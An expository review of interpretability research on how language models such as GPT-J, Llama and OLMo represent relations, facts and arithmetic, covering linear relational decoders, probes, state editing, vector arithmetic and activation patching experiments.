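Hernandez and colleagues inverted the decoders to edit the entity's state, for example to change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar. On average, 81% of the edits succeeded. Across relations, edit success correlated with faithfulness at 0.84.

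Some of Hernandez and colleagues' choices raised that figure. They selected β for the best agreement between the two measures, and at β = 1 the correlation is 0.58. They also chose the layer and the number of matrix directions for each relation to make the edits work as well as possible. When they chose the layer and number of directions for faithfulness instead, the correlation fell to 0.74.

Edits succeed more often than decoders do, sometimes by a wide margin. For currencies, edits succeed 98% of the time and decoders 58%. This is probably because an edit only has to bring the state close enough to another entity's for the model's own nonlinear layers to produce the new answer, while the decoder has to replace those layers with a linear map.

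Hernandez and colleagues also replaced Davis's whole state with Cat Stevens's, as an upper bound on how well an edit could do. For the relations they plotted layer by layer, the calculated edits did about as well. Pasting in the output state for "guitar" did worse, so the edits do more than write the answer at the position of the name. But their measure would also count an edit as a success if it replaced everything about Davis, including his birthplace, with Cat Stevens's details. The results therefore show that the model responds to the directions in the decoder, but not that the instrument is a separate part of the state that one can change on its own.

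### Do large answer sets explain the failures?

No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model on company CEOs in more than 6% of cases. They write that GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, although their table gives an average of 90. By either count, the model could retrieve many CEO facts that the linear decoder failed to reproduce.

The relations that a linear map fits worst tend to have names of people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest this may be because there are so many possible names that the model cannot reliably encode them linearly at a single layer. It may instead use a more complicated scheme spread over several layers.

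Their results only partly support this. Of the ten relations with more than 75 possible answers, the three linguistic ones (past tenses, superlatives and antonyms) score between 69% and 95%, and the seven factual ones score between 6% and 44%. Some relations with few possible answers also score low, such as Pokémon evolutions (44 answers, 15%) and the companies that make products (30 answers, 31%).

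It may matter more whether the answer can be predicted from the entity's name. "Walk" almost determines "walked", so a model can use one transformation for most verbs. A company's name doesn't determine who runs it, so the model has to learn each case separately. But the model also has to learn each country's capital separately, and linear maps decode capitals well. Perhaps facts about countries appear so often in training that the model encodes them consistently in the country's hidden state, but Hernandez and colleagues didn't measure frequency.

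There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that size alone is the obstacle. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that a vector can hold answers from very large sets at little cost. Suppose that there are N entities and R relations, and that each relation pairs the entities at random with N possible answers. They give every answer a code v of 6 log₂ N numbers, each of which is +1 or −1. The vector for an entity is a stack of R such codes, one for its answer to each relation:

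s = (v_1, v_2, …, v_R, 0)

The vector for relation number j is all zeros except for the last entry, which is j. The attention layer adds the two together. The perceptron then has to keep block j and delete the others, and it does so by computing for each block m

max(v_m − f, 0) − max(−v_m − f, 0), where f = 2|j − m|

In the requested block, f is 0 and the expression equals v_m. In every other block, f is at least 2, and since the entries of v_m are only +1 or −1, both terms are zero. The relation therefore selects which block is read, and for any one relation the whole procedure is a linear decoder whose matrix copies that block.

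The length of a block grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, so a code for the 968 fathers in Hernandez and colleagues' data would need only about twice as many numbers as a code for the 24 capitals.

Ravfogel and colleagues found something similar when they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 entities, with up to 16 relations. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough to learn every fact, whereas the construction would use 1,153. A linear map fitted to each relation then recovered the answers almost perfectly for entities not used in the fitting, even though each relation had 4,096 possible answers and every entity had a different one. A large answer set therefore does not in itself rule out a linear decoder. However, a real model has to store many more relations in the same vector, and some facts appear far more often than others in its training data.

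When the vectors were too short, the models' mistakes also followed the predicted pattern. With 48 numbers per vector, a model got 59% of the facts right, and 84% of its errors were correct answers to another question about the same entity, compared with 0.37% expected if the errors were random.

Ravfogel and colleagues also changed the answer to one relation and checked whether the entity's other answers stayed the same. The GPT-J experiments didn't include this check. In these small models, the changes were highly selective. They then replaced all the facts with new random ones, calculated entity vectors that would encode them, and left the perceptron unchanged. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions without further training, so the perceptron had learned to select an answer from whatever the entity vector contained.

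To answer a two-step question in a single pass by selection alone, this scheme needs a block in the vector for every pair of relations, which is 256 blocks for 16 relations. As an alternative, Ravfogel and colleagues construct a wide perceptron that looks up each fact in turn over several layers. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, the original 16 blocks are enough, because each written entity has its own vector.

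### Better probes find more linear relations

Eight examples and a set of derivatives are a limited basis for finding a linear map, and two studies from 2026 used more thorough searches. Ravfogel and colleagues tested five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 42 relations for 4,610 entities (people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages) and trained a linear probe for each relation on 80% of the entities. On the rest, the probes ranked the correct first token highest in 58% to 66% of cases for people and 33% to 46% for films, depending on the model.

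The AI model Claude had compiled these facts, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. In the three models they tried, the probes were right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

Hernandez and colleagues' decoders predict the last hidden state, o. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes instead predict the answer's output embedding, the vector that the output head uses to score the corresponding word. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as the more demanding test and say that the earlier study reported a lack of linear encoding for output embeddings. They attribute their own success in finding it to more data per relation and a training objective that ignores vector length.

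The conflict may be smaller than this suggests. In their editing experiments, Hernandez and colleagues replaced the entity's state with the output embedding for an answer, which worked less well than replacing it with the state of a suitable entity. The two vectors are therefore not interchangeable, but a linear map could still turn one into the other. Ravfogel and colleagues did not intervene on the pretrained models, so they have no evidence that those models use the maps their probes learned.

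Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, set a stricter standard for a match by requiring the probe to reproduce the probabilities the model assigns to all the permitted answers, not just the most likely one. If the model gives "past" 70% and "present" 30%, the probe should too. They trained the probe to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

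The experiment used four properties of sentences: language, tense, whether the sentence expresses an opinion, and whether it is true. The probe received the hidden state for the sentence without the question and predicted how the model would answer when asked. At the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the probe's top answer matched the model's with an F1 score of 0.98 for language, where 1 is perfect. For tense and truth, the score exceeded 0.90 in both Llama and the smaller Gemma 2.

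Valer and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Hernandez and colleagues' method, which scored close to their own method only for truth. We can't attribute the whole gap to the derivatives, because the older method needed a different prompt. With that prompt, Gemma's own answers about language were heavily skewed towards "Arabic" and "Swahili". Still, a low score from eight derivatives does not prove that no linear map exists.

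A probe can score highly even when the model it predicts is often wrong. The probe predicted Llama's responses on the opinion test with a score of 0.88, although Llama was slightly worse at recognising opinions than a rule that always gives the most common answer. A probe can also score highly without using the sentence if the model gives nearly the same response every time, as Gemma did in this test.

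### Errors that follow a pattern

*Non-linear relational composition in large language models* (McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya, 2025) reports that decoders generalise better to facts that the model retrieves accurately than to uncertain ones, and better between entities with similar meanings. If relations were linear apart from random noise, the decoders' mistakes would show no such patterns. In an earlier abstract, *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear*, the model is GPT-J and the colour of a banana is given as an example.

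We would expect this effect of similarity from a tangent to a curved surface. A decoder computed from a banana and a lemon should do well on a pineapple and less well on a fire engine. McCoy and colleagues conclude that how a model applies a relation depends on the meaning of the entity, and compare this with how people interpret adjectives. One could still use a separate decoder for each region of similar entities, but the relation would then no longer have a single component that works for every entity.

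Models also seem more likely to make up answers when a relation is linear. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 3,000 questions about invented entities. The right response was to decline, but the models often answered anyway, for example by placing the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. Across 15 relations, the more linear a relation was for real entities, the more often the models made up an answer for fictitious ones, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

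Their measure of linearity differs from faithfulness. They fitted a linear map by regression and asked how much closer it brought the entity's state to the direction of the correct answer:

cos(W s + b, o) − cos(s, o)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Finding the country of a landmark scores 0.94, although Hernandez and colleagues' decoder matched GPT-J in only 36% of cases. Both results could be true if the vectors for different countries point in similar directions, because a map can then get close to the right answer by pointing towards countries in general, without identifying the right one. Company CEO scores 0.62, which is low for this measure. Across 28 relations, the cosine correlates closely with faithfulness, at 0.86 or higher.

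A formula like W s + b could explain the invented answers. If s contains no country, the constant b still pushes the output towards a typical country. For the more linear relations, the four models' wrong answers about real entities were also more likely to be of the right type, such as a wrong country rather than a nonexistent person.

But Lu and colleagues did not apply their maps to the invented entities, and they stress that their evidence is correlational. A country is also easier to guess than a CEO's name, regardless of how the model works internally. They tried to control for how concentrated the possible answers are, but acknowledge that they could not fully separate this from linearity.

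### Where the answer comes from

We can't infer from a faithful decoder which part of the model supplied the answer. Hernandez and colleagues' matrix for capitals starts after layer 3 of GPT-J's 28 layers and approximates all the computation from there to the output. The capital may already be in the state at layer 3, or later layers may add it in a way that happens to be nearly linear over the countries tested.

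Ravfogel and colleagues' small models show that two models can give the same answers even if a linear map can recover the facts from the entity vectors of only one of them. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers fixed the entity vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the network. With enough dimensions, these models also learned every fact, but a linear map from the entity vectors did no better than chance because the facts were in the other weights.

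A good decoder also doesn't mean that the model has saved much space. One vector for France can serve 50 relations only if it holds the answers to all 50. When the facts are random, the model has to store all of that information somewhere. Ravfogel and colleagues note that their construction needs about as many parameters in total as earlier constructions that store facts in the perceptron.

Hernandez and colleagues measured how often GPT-J fails to output a true answer that can be decoded from its hidden states. They used 11,891 prompts designed to mislead the model, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking it to complete the sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer in 2% of cases, while applying the relation's decoder to the hidden state at the last mention of the entity gave it in 54%. When the prompt stated the falsehood once and told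 the model to repeat it exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%.

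## Fitting facts and arithmetic with one shared decoder

Fitting a separate decoder to each relation reveals little about whether the relations have anything in common. Christ and colleagues instead trained one small network to produce the decoders for a collection of relations, and tested it on facts and on arithmetic. Contrary to the usual claim, the network could build accurate decoders for operations such as "plus 6" without being given any examples of them, but it could rarely do the same for factual relations.

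### From a relation's name to its decoder

In the arithmetic experiment, the network uses the tensor form to answer "13 plus 6" as follows:

1. GPT-J supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for the relation "plus 6" and another for the entity 13.
2. One projection matrix shortens the relation's vector to 10 numbers, and another shortens the entity's vector to 300.
3. The core of the network is a stack of ten matrices, each with 300 rows and 300 columns. The ten numbers for "plus 6" are the weights for adding these matrices together, which gives a single matrix M_r.
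4. The network applies M_r to the shortened vector for 13, and a third projection matrix expands the result to 4,096 numbers.
5. GPT-J's output head turns the result into an answer.

Together, these steps give the relation a linear decoder

W_r = P_o M_r P_s

where P_s and P_o are the projection matrices for the entity and the answer. Only M_r changes from one relation to the next. The three projections have 4,096 × (300 + 10 + 300) entries and the core has 300 × 10 × 300, which makes about 3.4 million in total. Separate full-sized matrices for the 50 operations in the experiment would have 839 million.

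Training leaves GPT-J unchanged. For each example, the researchers adjust the projections and the core to raise the probability that the output head gives to the first token of the true answer. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues' method, this one doesn't use GPT-J's layers after the entity's vector, so the network may learn a way to get from 13 to 19 that GPT-J doesn't use.

### Compressing 47 relations

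Christ and colleagues first trained networks of various sizes on Hernandez and colleagues' 47 relations. Networks with fewer than a million parameters gave more correct answers than 47 full-sized matrices computed from derivatives, which together have 788 million parameters and an average faithfulness of 41%.

This comparison favours the networks. The derivatives came from only eight examples per relation, and the formula left out Hernandez and colleagues' correction factor β, which had raised faithfulness considerably. A network with a million parameters also has roughly 90 for each of the about 11,000 facts, which gives it some room to memorise.

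A fairer comparison is with separate low-rank matrices, one per relation, which the researchers trained on the same answers. A low-rank matrix uses only a few directions in the entity's vector. The shared networks did better than these matrices at similar sizes, so sharing does save parameters, although a total of a million parameters allows each of the 47 relations a matrix with only two such directions. Christ and colleagues argue that the saving can't come only from near-duplicates, because most of the 47 decoders don't work for one another's relations. Passing the relation's vector through an extra nonlinear network first made the results worse.

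The shared network had modest results on entities that the researchers had left out of training. It did at least as well as always giving the most common answer on 34 of the original 47 relations. On an extended set of 79 relations, it averaged 42% accuracy, compared with 30% for that baseline, but it did worse than the baseline on 22 of them. Small samples may partly explain this, since many of these relations have only 20 to 40 examples, while Ravfogel and colleagues had thousands of entities for their more successful probes.

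### Trying each decoder on other relations

To find out what the decoders have in common, Christ and colleagues applied each one to the entities of every other relation. For example, they took the decoder for the gender associated with an occupation, applied it to university degrees, and counted how often it gave the gender associated with the degree. With 79 relations, this produces a table of 6,241 scores.

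Most decoders work best on their own relation, but the table also has groups of relations whose decoders are largely interchangeable. The decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a degree and a personal characteristic all score about 65% on one another's entities. The occupation decoder does better on characteristics than the decoder fitted to characteristics. Another group contains relations whose answer is a country, such as the country of a landmark and the country where people speak a given language. The decoders for a fruit's inside and outside colours are also interchangeable, though neither gets more than about 30% right.

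Some blocks have little to do with meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because "greatest" often begins with the same token as "great". The decoder for a computer chip's manufacturer also works for the mathematician a theorem is named after, because in both relations the entity's name usually contains the answer.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract broad properties rather than distinct relations. On this view, "country of a landmark" and "country of a language" are the same operation, which finds a country in whatever vector it receives. The blocks also appear in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. They don't always match the categories people would choose. The researchers expected one block for gender and found two, one for roles such as occupations and one for people's names. They also expected a block for age, but the decoders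 for an animal's young and for the typical age of people in an occupation didn't work on each other's entities at all.

The gender block is weak evidence for property extraction because there are only two possible answers. A decoder that ignores the entity can score 50% or more on its own relation, and may do about as well on the others. The country block is stronger evidence because there are many possible answers.

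There is better evidence in Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, who took decoders apart instead of moving them whole. They computed decoders W s + b from derivatives in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and exchanged the entity-dependent parts, W s, between two relations while leaving the constants in place. For countries, they used 22 whose capital isn't their largest city, so that a decoder couldn't get both questions right with one answer. These are the numbers of correct answers:

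| Relation | Entities | Own W s | W s from the other relation | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country → largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete → position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete → sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The capital decoder did just as well with the largest-city matrix in place of its own. In these pairs, the matrix seems to bring out facts about the entity, and the constant selects the kind of answer. The rule is then close to W s + b_r, with the same W for both relations, which is addition after a shared transformation. But OLMo answered all 22 questions about capitals correctly and the decoder got only 12 right, so we learn little from the experiment about how the model answers the other ten.

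If the matrix mostly brings out facts about the entity, we should be able to predict a decoder's success without knowing the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with neutral prompts such as "France is known for". They computed derivatives for each prompt, used them to decode the entity's state, and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Over 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo, but only at 0.43 in GPT-J, which Christ and colleagues used for most of their results. The prediction also fails where there are very few possible answers. For example, a decoder can do well on the gender of first names by choosing between two words, even though nobody is chiefly known for having a male first name.

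### New entities and new relations

There are two ways to test a decoder for "capital of" on held-out data. In a test on new entities, the network is trained on the capitals of some countries and must then give the capital of a country left out of training. In a test on new relations, the network is trained on no capitals. It receives only the vector for "capital of" and must build a suitable decoder from what it learned about other relations, such as those for languages and currencies. The second test is much harder, and it bears more directly on the claim that a model has reusable parts for relations.

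Christ and colleagues tested the network on the extended set by leaving 20 of the 79 relations out of training. It did better than always giving the most common answer on 15 of the 20, but it produced good decoders only for relations so close to one in the training set that the two decoders were effectively interchangeable. For instance, when the answer to a new relation was also a country, the network reused its existing decoder for countries.

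For arithmetic, they treated addition and subtraction of fixed numbers as relations. The 50 operators were:

- plus 0 to plus 19, and plus 33, 50, 57, 73 and 100
- minus 1 to minus 20, and minus 33, 50, 57, 73 and 100

"Plus 0" has 201 examples, "plus 1" has 200 and "plus 100" has 101, which implies that the numbers run from 0 to about 200. The dataset also contains multiplication and division, but the researchers didn't use them in their experiments.

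The network was trained on a random three quarters of the operators and tested on the rest, using three random seeds. Average faithfulness was 99.2% on the training operators and 96% on the test operators.

To achieve this, the network had to produce a new decoder that was right for nearly every number. It can't have reused an existing decoder, as it did with facts, because the decoder for "plus 7" gives the wrong answer to every "plus 6" question. Always giving the most common answer wouldn't help either, since all 195 answers for "plus 6" are different.

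### Why arithmetic is easier for this network

Because each decoder is a weighted sum, the network can interpolate between relations. Suppose that the vector for "plus 6" lies halfway between those for "plus 5" and "plus 7". Then

W_6 s = (W_5 s + W_7 s) / 2

For 13, the output is halfway between the vectors for 18 and 20. If the model places numbers at equal steps along a line, that point is 19. Averaging doesn't work for facts, because there is no reason for the point halfway between "Paris" and "French" to be "euro", even if the vector for "currency of" lay between those for "capital of" and "language of".

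GPT-J's representations of numbers have some of the order that this requires. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 99 vary most along a direction that tracks the number's size roughly linearly, and that the states also contain repeating patterns. There is similar evidence for operators from small transformers trained to add a fixed number k. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that these models represent the values of k as vectors that lie along a line when there are 4, 8 or 16 values. With 32 values, the models reached only about 90% accuracy.

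Christ and colleagues tested how much this order matters by replacing GPT-J's vectors with random ones. With random vectors for the relations, the network could still memorise its training examples perfectly, but its accuracy on held-out examples fell drastically. With random vectors for the numbers and answers, small networks scored close to zero even on their training examples. Full-sized matrices could have fitted even these random vectors, so the small networks presumably failed because they had too few parameters to memorise examples that followed no pattern.

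The comparison with facts is also uneven because the operators are ordered. Forty of the 50 operators belong to two unbroken runs, so a randomly chosen operator usually has close neighbours on both sides in the training set. Most of the factual relations have no such neighbours to interpolate between. A closer comparison would use facts that also come in regular steps, such as "the month two after" and "the month three after". The arithmetic experiment also didn't test the network beyond its range, for example on "plus 150" or on numbers in the thousands.

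An older experiment suggests that facts can pass the test on new relations if the relations form a regular system. *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships* (Sutskever and Hinton, 2008) learned a 4 × 4 matrix for every entity and relation from scratch, without a language model. In one task, they removed every example of an operator such as "plus 4" in arithmetic modulo 12. The system learned about the operator only from statements connecting it to numbers and other operators, for example that 4 is to "plus 4" as 2 is to "plus 2". It then got an average of between 1.0 and 3.6 of 12 questions wrong for the four operators they tested.

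Sutskever and Hinton did the same with two family trees. They removed all examples of "has father" and gave the system only the fact that this relation is the counterpart of "has mother", as "has brother" is of "has sister". In four of five runs, the system answered all 12 questions about fathers correctly, and in the fifth it got all of them wrong. For "has aunt", it got half the questions wrong on average. So a system of this kind can sometimes infer a new factual relation from its connections to other relations. They also tried generating a relation's matrix from a vector, as Christ and colleagues later did, but this generalised slightly less well.

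### Right answers that the model may not give

The 96% measures agreement with correct arithmetic, not with GPT-J's answers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, GPT-J got 80.5% of 10,000 addition problems right. The two sets of problems are different, so we can't compare the percentages directly, but a fitted decoder could give a correct sum where the model gives a wrong one. Elsewhere, Rohweder and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring their decoders against the model's own answers, as Hernandez and colleagues did, but they don't do this in the arithmetic experiment.

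The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-J represents numbers and operators with vectors orderly enough for a simple rule, linear in each vector, to turn the pair into the right sum. In this experiment the trained network applies that rule. GPT-J itself may use another method or may apply the same rule less reliably.

The result is also some evidence about combining two numbers, even though the operators are unary and each decoder has only one free input. To build a decoder for an unseen "plus 6", the network has to get the 6 from the relation's vector. It then combines information about the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates, much as one would to add two positions on a circle. The experiment doesn't cover a full range of second numbers, since it includes only 25 amounts to add and 25 to subtract.

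No one appears to have published a direct replication of the arithmetic test or a reply to it. Christ and colleagues report results only for GPT-J. They also didn't use the decoders to edit GPT-J's hidden states, as Hernandez and colleagues did to change the instrument the model named for Miles Davis. Such an edit could show whether moving the state for 13 towards the one for 14 makes GPT-J answer 20 instead of 19.

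## Changing the relation and the entity separately

A fitted decoder can reproduce a model's answers even if the model itself doesn't represent the relation and the entity separately. To test whether the model does, researchers change one and keep the other fixed. For example, they can use four prompts that ask for the capital of France, the language of France, the capital of Japan and the language of Japan. They can then compare the model's hidden states on these prompts, or copy a state from one prompt into another.

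Such experiments can provide evidence of additivity, separate timing or separate storage. Additivity means that changing the relation has the same effect on the hidden state for every entity, so the interaction is zero. Separate timing means that the relation and the entity start to control the answer in different layers. Separate storage means that the model keeps different pieces of knowledge in different weights.

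A model can have any of these properties without the others. It could identify the relation "capital of" by layer 10, incorporate "France" at layer 20 and then apply a matrix W_capital, which would give it separate timing and a large interaction. Another model could add the relation and the entity in the same layer. Two relations could depend on entirely different weights even if each only adds a constant vector.

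### One vector for every capital

A direct test of additivity is to take a vector from a prompt about one country and add it while the model processes a prompt about another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran this kind of test with capital cities, upper-case letters and past tenses in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*.

They first applied the output head of GPT2-Medium, a model with 24 layers, to the hidden state at the final position after each layer. When the prompt asked for the capital of Poland, the first layers gave nonsense. From layer 15 the top prediction was "Poland", and at layer 19 it switched abruptly to "Warsaw". The switch came from the perceptron in layer 19, whose output the model adds to the hidden state. The researchers saved this output and called it o_city.

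If o_city represents only the relation, adding it to a state for China should produce Beijing. To exclude other hints about capitals, the researchers used prompts that repeat a meaningless phrase such as "table mug free China", so that the model expects "China" as the next word. They then replaced the perceptron outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. The right capital became the top prediction for 21.3% of countries. The corresponding vectors for the other two tasks made the right answer the top prediction in 53.5% of cases for upper-case letters and 7.8% for past tenses.

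The vector had a wider effect than the 21.3% suggests, since it raised the right capital's average rank from about 10th to about 3rd. But 10th among roughly 50,000 tokens is already high, so the state for China must have made Beijing a likely output even without the vector. For about 37% of countries, the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated these countries with their capitals.

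Upper-casing gave the clearest evidence of addition. The intact model capitalised colour words correctly in 41% of cases. Removing the perceptrons in the top third of the network reduced this to 4.5%, and replacing them with the single upper-casing vector raised it to 29.5%. Subtracting the vector produced lower-case letters.

In GPT-J, the vectors worked well for upper-casing but less well for capital cities and past tenses. Hernandez and colleagues' linear decoder for capital cities matched 88% of answers in GPT-J, so the relation may require a matrix there rather than a fixed shift.

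The researchers tried six further tasks and found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, where no two entities share an answer. We would expect this from the algebra. Brazil and Portugal have the same official language, so exact addition would require

s_Brazil + b_language = s_Portugal + b_language

which is possible only if the two countries have the same vector.

The mechanism also seems specific to facts the model learned in training. When the prompt already included the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the top prediction became "Warsaw" at layer 16, without passing through "Poland". In another test, the researchers removed 24 perceptrons, with 39 billion parameters between them, from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. Accuracy fell by 73 points, to 1%, when BLOOM had to capitalise a colour word from the prompt. It fell by only 17 points when BLOOM could copy the word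 unchanged. Attention can do this copying by itself, so we learn little from o_city about how a model answers questions from facts in its prompt.

### Addition after a shared transformation

A hidden state for "Athens" contains the word's spelling and grammar as well as its meaning, and these can interfere with the addition. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of Llama-2-7b to filter them out. Some of the model's attention heads, called concept induction heads, copy the meaning of an earlier word rather than its exact tokens. Each head h has a matrix V_h, which reads from a hidden state, and a matrix O_h, which writes the result into another. The researchers added up the products for 80 of these heads:

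L = Σ_h O_h V_h

They put every word into the same neutral context, such as "She travelled to Athens", and applied L to the resulting state. They then calculated

L s_Athens − L s_Greece + L s_China

and checked whether the nearest word in the dataset was "Beijing". On analogies of this kind, the right word was nearest in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for the raw states. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when it answered after five worked examples.

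The matrix L is the same for countries and cities, so the rule is addition after a shared transformation, like the one Rohweder and colleagues' exchanges between decoders suggested. The rule also needs only part of the hidden state. On the tasks tested, it worked just as well with the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 directions.

But the best transformation depends on the relation. For spelling changes such as "code" to "coding", heads that copy exact tokens gave better results. Plural nouns worked with either kind of head, while verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token-copying heads.

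Opposites cannot fit the pattern at all. If adding one vector led from "possible" to "impossible" and also back again, then

possible − impossible = impossible − possible

and the two words would need identical vectors. A linear decoder could still handle this relation, because a matrix can reflect each word onto the other.

Feucht and colleagues show that the words' states have an additive pattern in a part of the space that certain heads read. They didn't ask the model for capitals in these sentences or put the calculated vectors back into the network, so their results don't show whether Llama uses the pattern to answer questions.

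*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines the addition at the final position, where the model forms its answer to prompts such as "s plays the sport of", where s is a person's name. Subject heads attend mostly to the person and add that person's attributes, including irrelevant ones. Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and add many possible sports. Both kinds of head support the correct answer. Mixed heads attend to both parts of the prompt and often favour the correct answer on their own.

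Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject heads for France raise the scores of "Paris", "French" and "euro" by 3 each, and the relation heads for "capital of" raise "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Rome" by 3 each. "Paris" then scores 6 and the other four words score 3. If these five words are the only candidates, the probability of "Paris" is 83%, compared with 32% with either set of heads alone and 20% with neither.

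The scores in this example add exactly, but the probabilities don't. Each set of heads alone adds about 12 percentage points to the probability of "Paris", while the two together add 63. Taking logarithms reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. An interaction in a model's probabilities, or in their logarithms, is therefore weak evidence about whether the components' contributions to the scores add.

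### Swapping capital(France) with language(Japan)

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) asked when the relation and the entity each start to control the answer. Agarwal tested four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on short prompts such as "The capital of France is". The prompts came from eight families: capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols.

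The main method was to patch activations at the final token, "is", from one prompt (the donor) into another (the receiver). If the donor is about the language of France and the receiver is about its capital, a successful patch changes the answer from Paris to French. This measures control by the relation. If the donor is instead about the capital of Japan, the answer should change to Tokyo, which Agarwal counts as control by the entity.

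Agarwal tested every second layer and dated the onset of control from the first layer at which more than 40% of the swaps succeeded, provided that they also did so at the next tested layer:

| Model | Layers in the model | Relation takes control | Entity takes control | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
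| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The relation came before the entity in every model at all four thresholds from 20% to 50%. The size of the gap is less certain, because it shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers at the 50% threshold.

A swap from language(France) to capital(France) could succeed because the donor's state already contains the answer "French". Agarwal therefore also used language(Japan) as the donor for capital(France). The model would output "Japanese" if the patch copied the donor's answer, and "French" if the patch carried only the relation, which the model would then apply to France. At the most effective middle layer in each model, the model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's entity in 79% to 86% of cases and copied the donor's answer in at most 11%.

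Agarwal could transfer "language of" from a sentence about Japan into a sentence about France without also transferring Japan. Controls with random vectors almost never produced such a result. This is strong evidence that the relation is a separable part of the state in the middle layers.

In late layers the same swap produces "Japanese". Agarwal describes this as the entity winning, but "Japanese" requires both the donor's relation and its entity. If only the entity had moved, the model would have answered "Tokyo", the capital of Japan. The late state may contain the finished answer, since patches from unrelated prompts also overwrote the output in over 90% of cases at their most effective layer. The experiment therefore shows when entity-specific information reaches the final token, but it doesn't isolate an entity component there.

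Patching the entity's position works in earlier layers than patching the final token. Agarwal replaced the state at "France" with the one from "Japan" and kept the relation the same. In early and middle layers, this changed the answer to Tokyo, or the equivalent in the other families, in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the final token worked in about 2.4%. In late layers, patching the entity's position worked in only 2% to 4% of cases, while patching the final token worked in 88% to 97%.

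Agarwal concludes that the model has the entity information in early layers and sends it to the final token in late layers. However, replacing the state at "France" in one of the first layers is almost the same as writing "Japan" in the prompt, because the remaining layers can still look up the capital. A high success rate in those early layers doesn't show that the inserted state already contained "Tokyo".

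Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) provide better evidence in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", then froze the state at her name after a chosen layer by copying it into every later layer. If the model still answers "German", it needs no further processing at that position. For most facts, the model still gave the answer when the state was frozen in the early to middle layers. This supports Agarwal's view that much of the processing of the entity is complete well before the result reaches the final token.

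Hochman and colleagues also looked for layers that the model could skip. In their illustrative example, the model still answered "German" when only layers 4 and 8 processed Merkel's state and the layers in between received states for Bill Gates. For most of the facts they tested, they found a second set of layers, larger and deeper in the model, that was also enough to produce the answer. So the layer at which a fact takes effect is a poor guide to where the model stores it.

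Agarwal found that relation information reaches the final token before entity information, but this order may depend partly on the wording of the prompts. Every template names the relation before the entity, as in "The plural of {X} is", so the state at the entity's position can already depend on the relation. Prompts such as "France's capital is" would test whether the order holds when the entity comes first. Agarwal notes that Geva and colleagues had earlier found the same order with a different method, which intervenes on attention between positions.

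Another experiment comes closer to testing additivity. Agarwal averaged the difference in state between prompts with the same entity and different relations, and added the average to the state. In middle layers, this changed the relation as intended in 62% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Vectors for changing the entity worked in 1% to 25% of cases in middle layers and 43% to 95% in late ones. A common vector can therefore often switch the relation, but the success rate doesn't measure how large the remaining interaction is.

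None of the eight families tests arithmetic or logic. The family of opposites concerns pairs of words, not whether one statement follows from another. One could patch "13 plus 6" into "20 minus 6" in the same way, but we cannot tell from Agarwal's results whether the parts of a fact separate more cleanly than the parts of a sum.

### How much interaction to expect

Neural networks can produce a small interaction even when there is none in what they learn. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word and its grammatical class had separate effects on the next token. They averaged the hidden states for each word i in each class c, and split the average M(i, c) as follows:

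M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall mean, α(i) is the effect of the word, β(c) is the effect of the class and γ(i, c) is the interaction. Networks with a simple nonlinear step learned an interaction even in languages that had none. In the widest networks, its median share of the representation was about 0.6%. A network without the nonlinear step cannot learn an interaction in these languages, because a linear function of additive inputs is itself additive.

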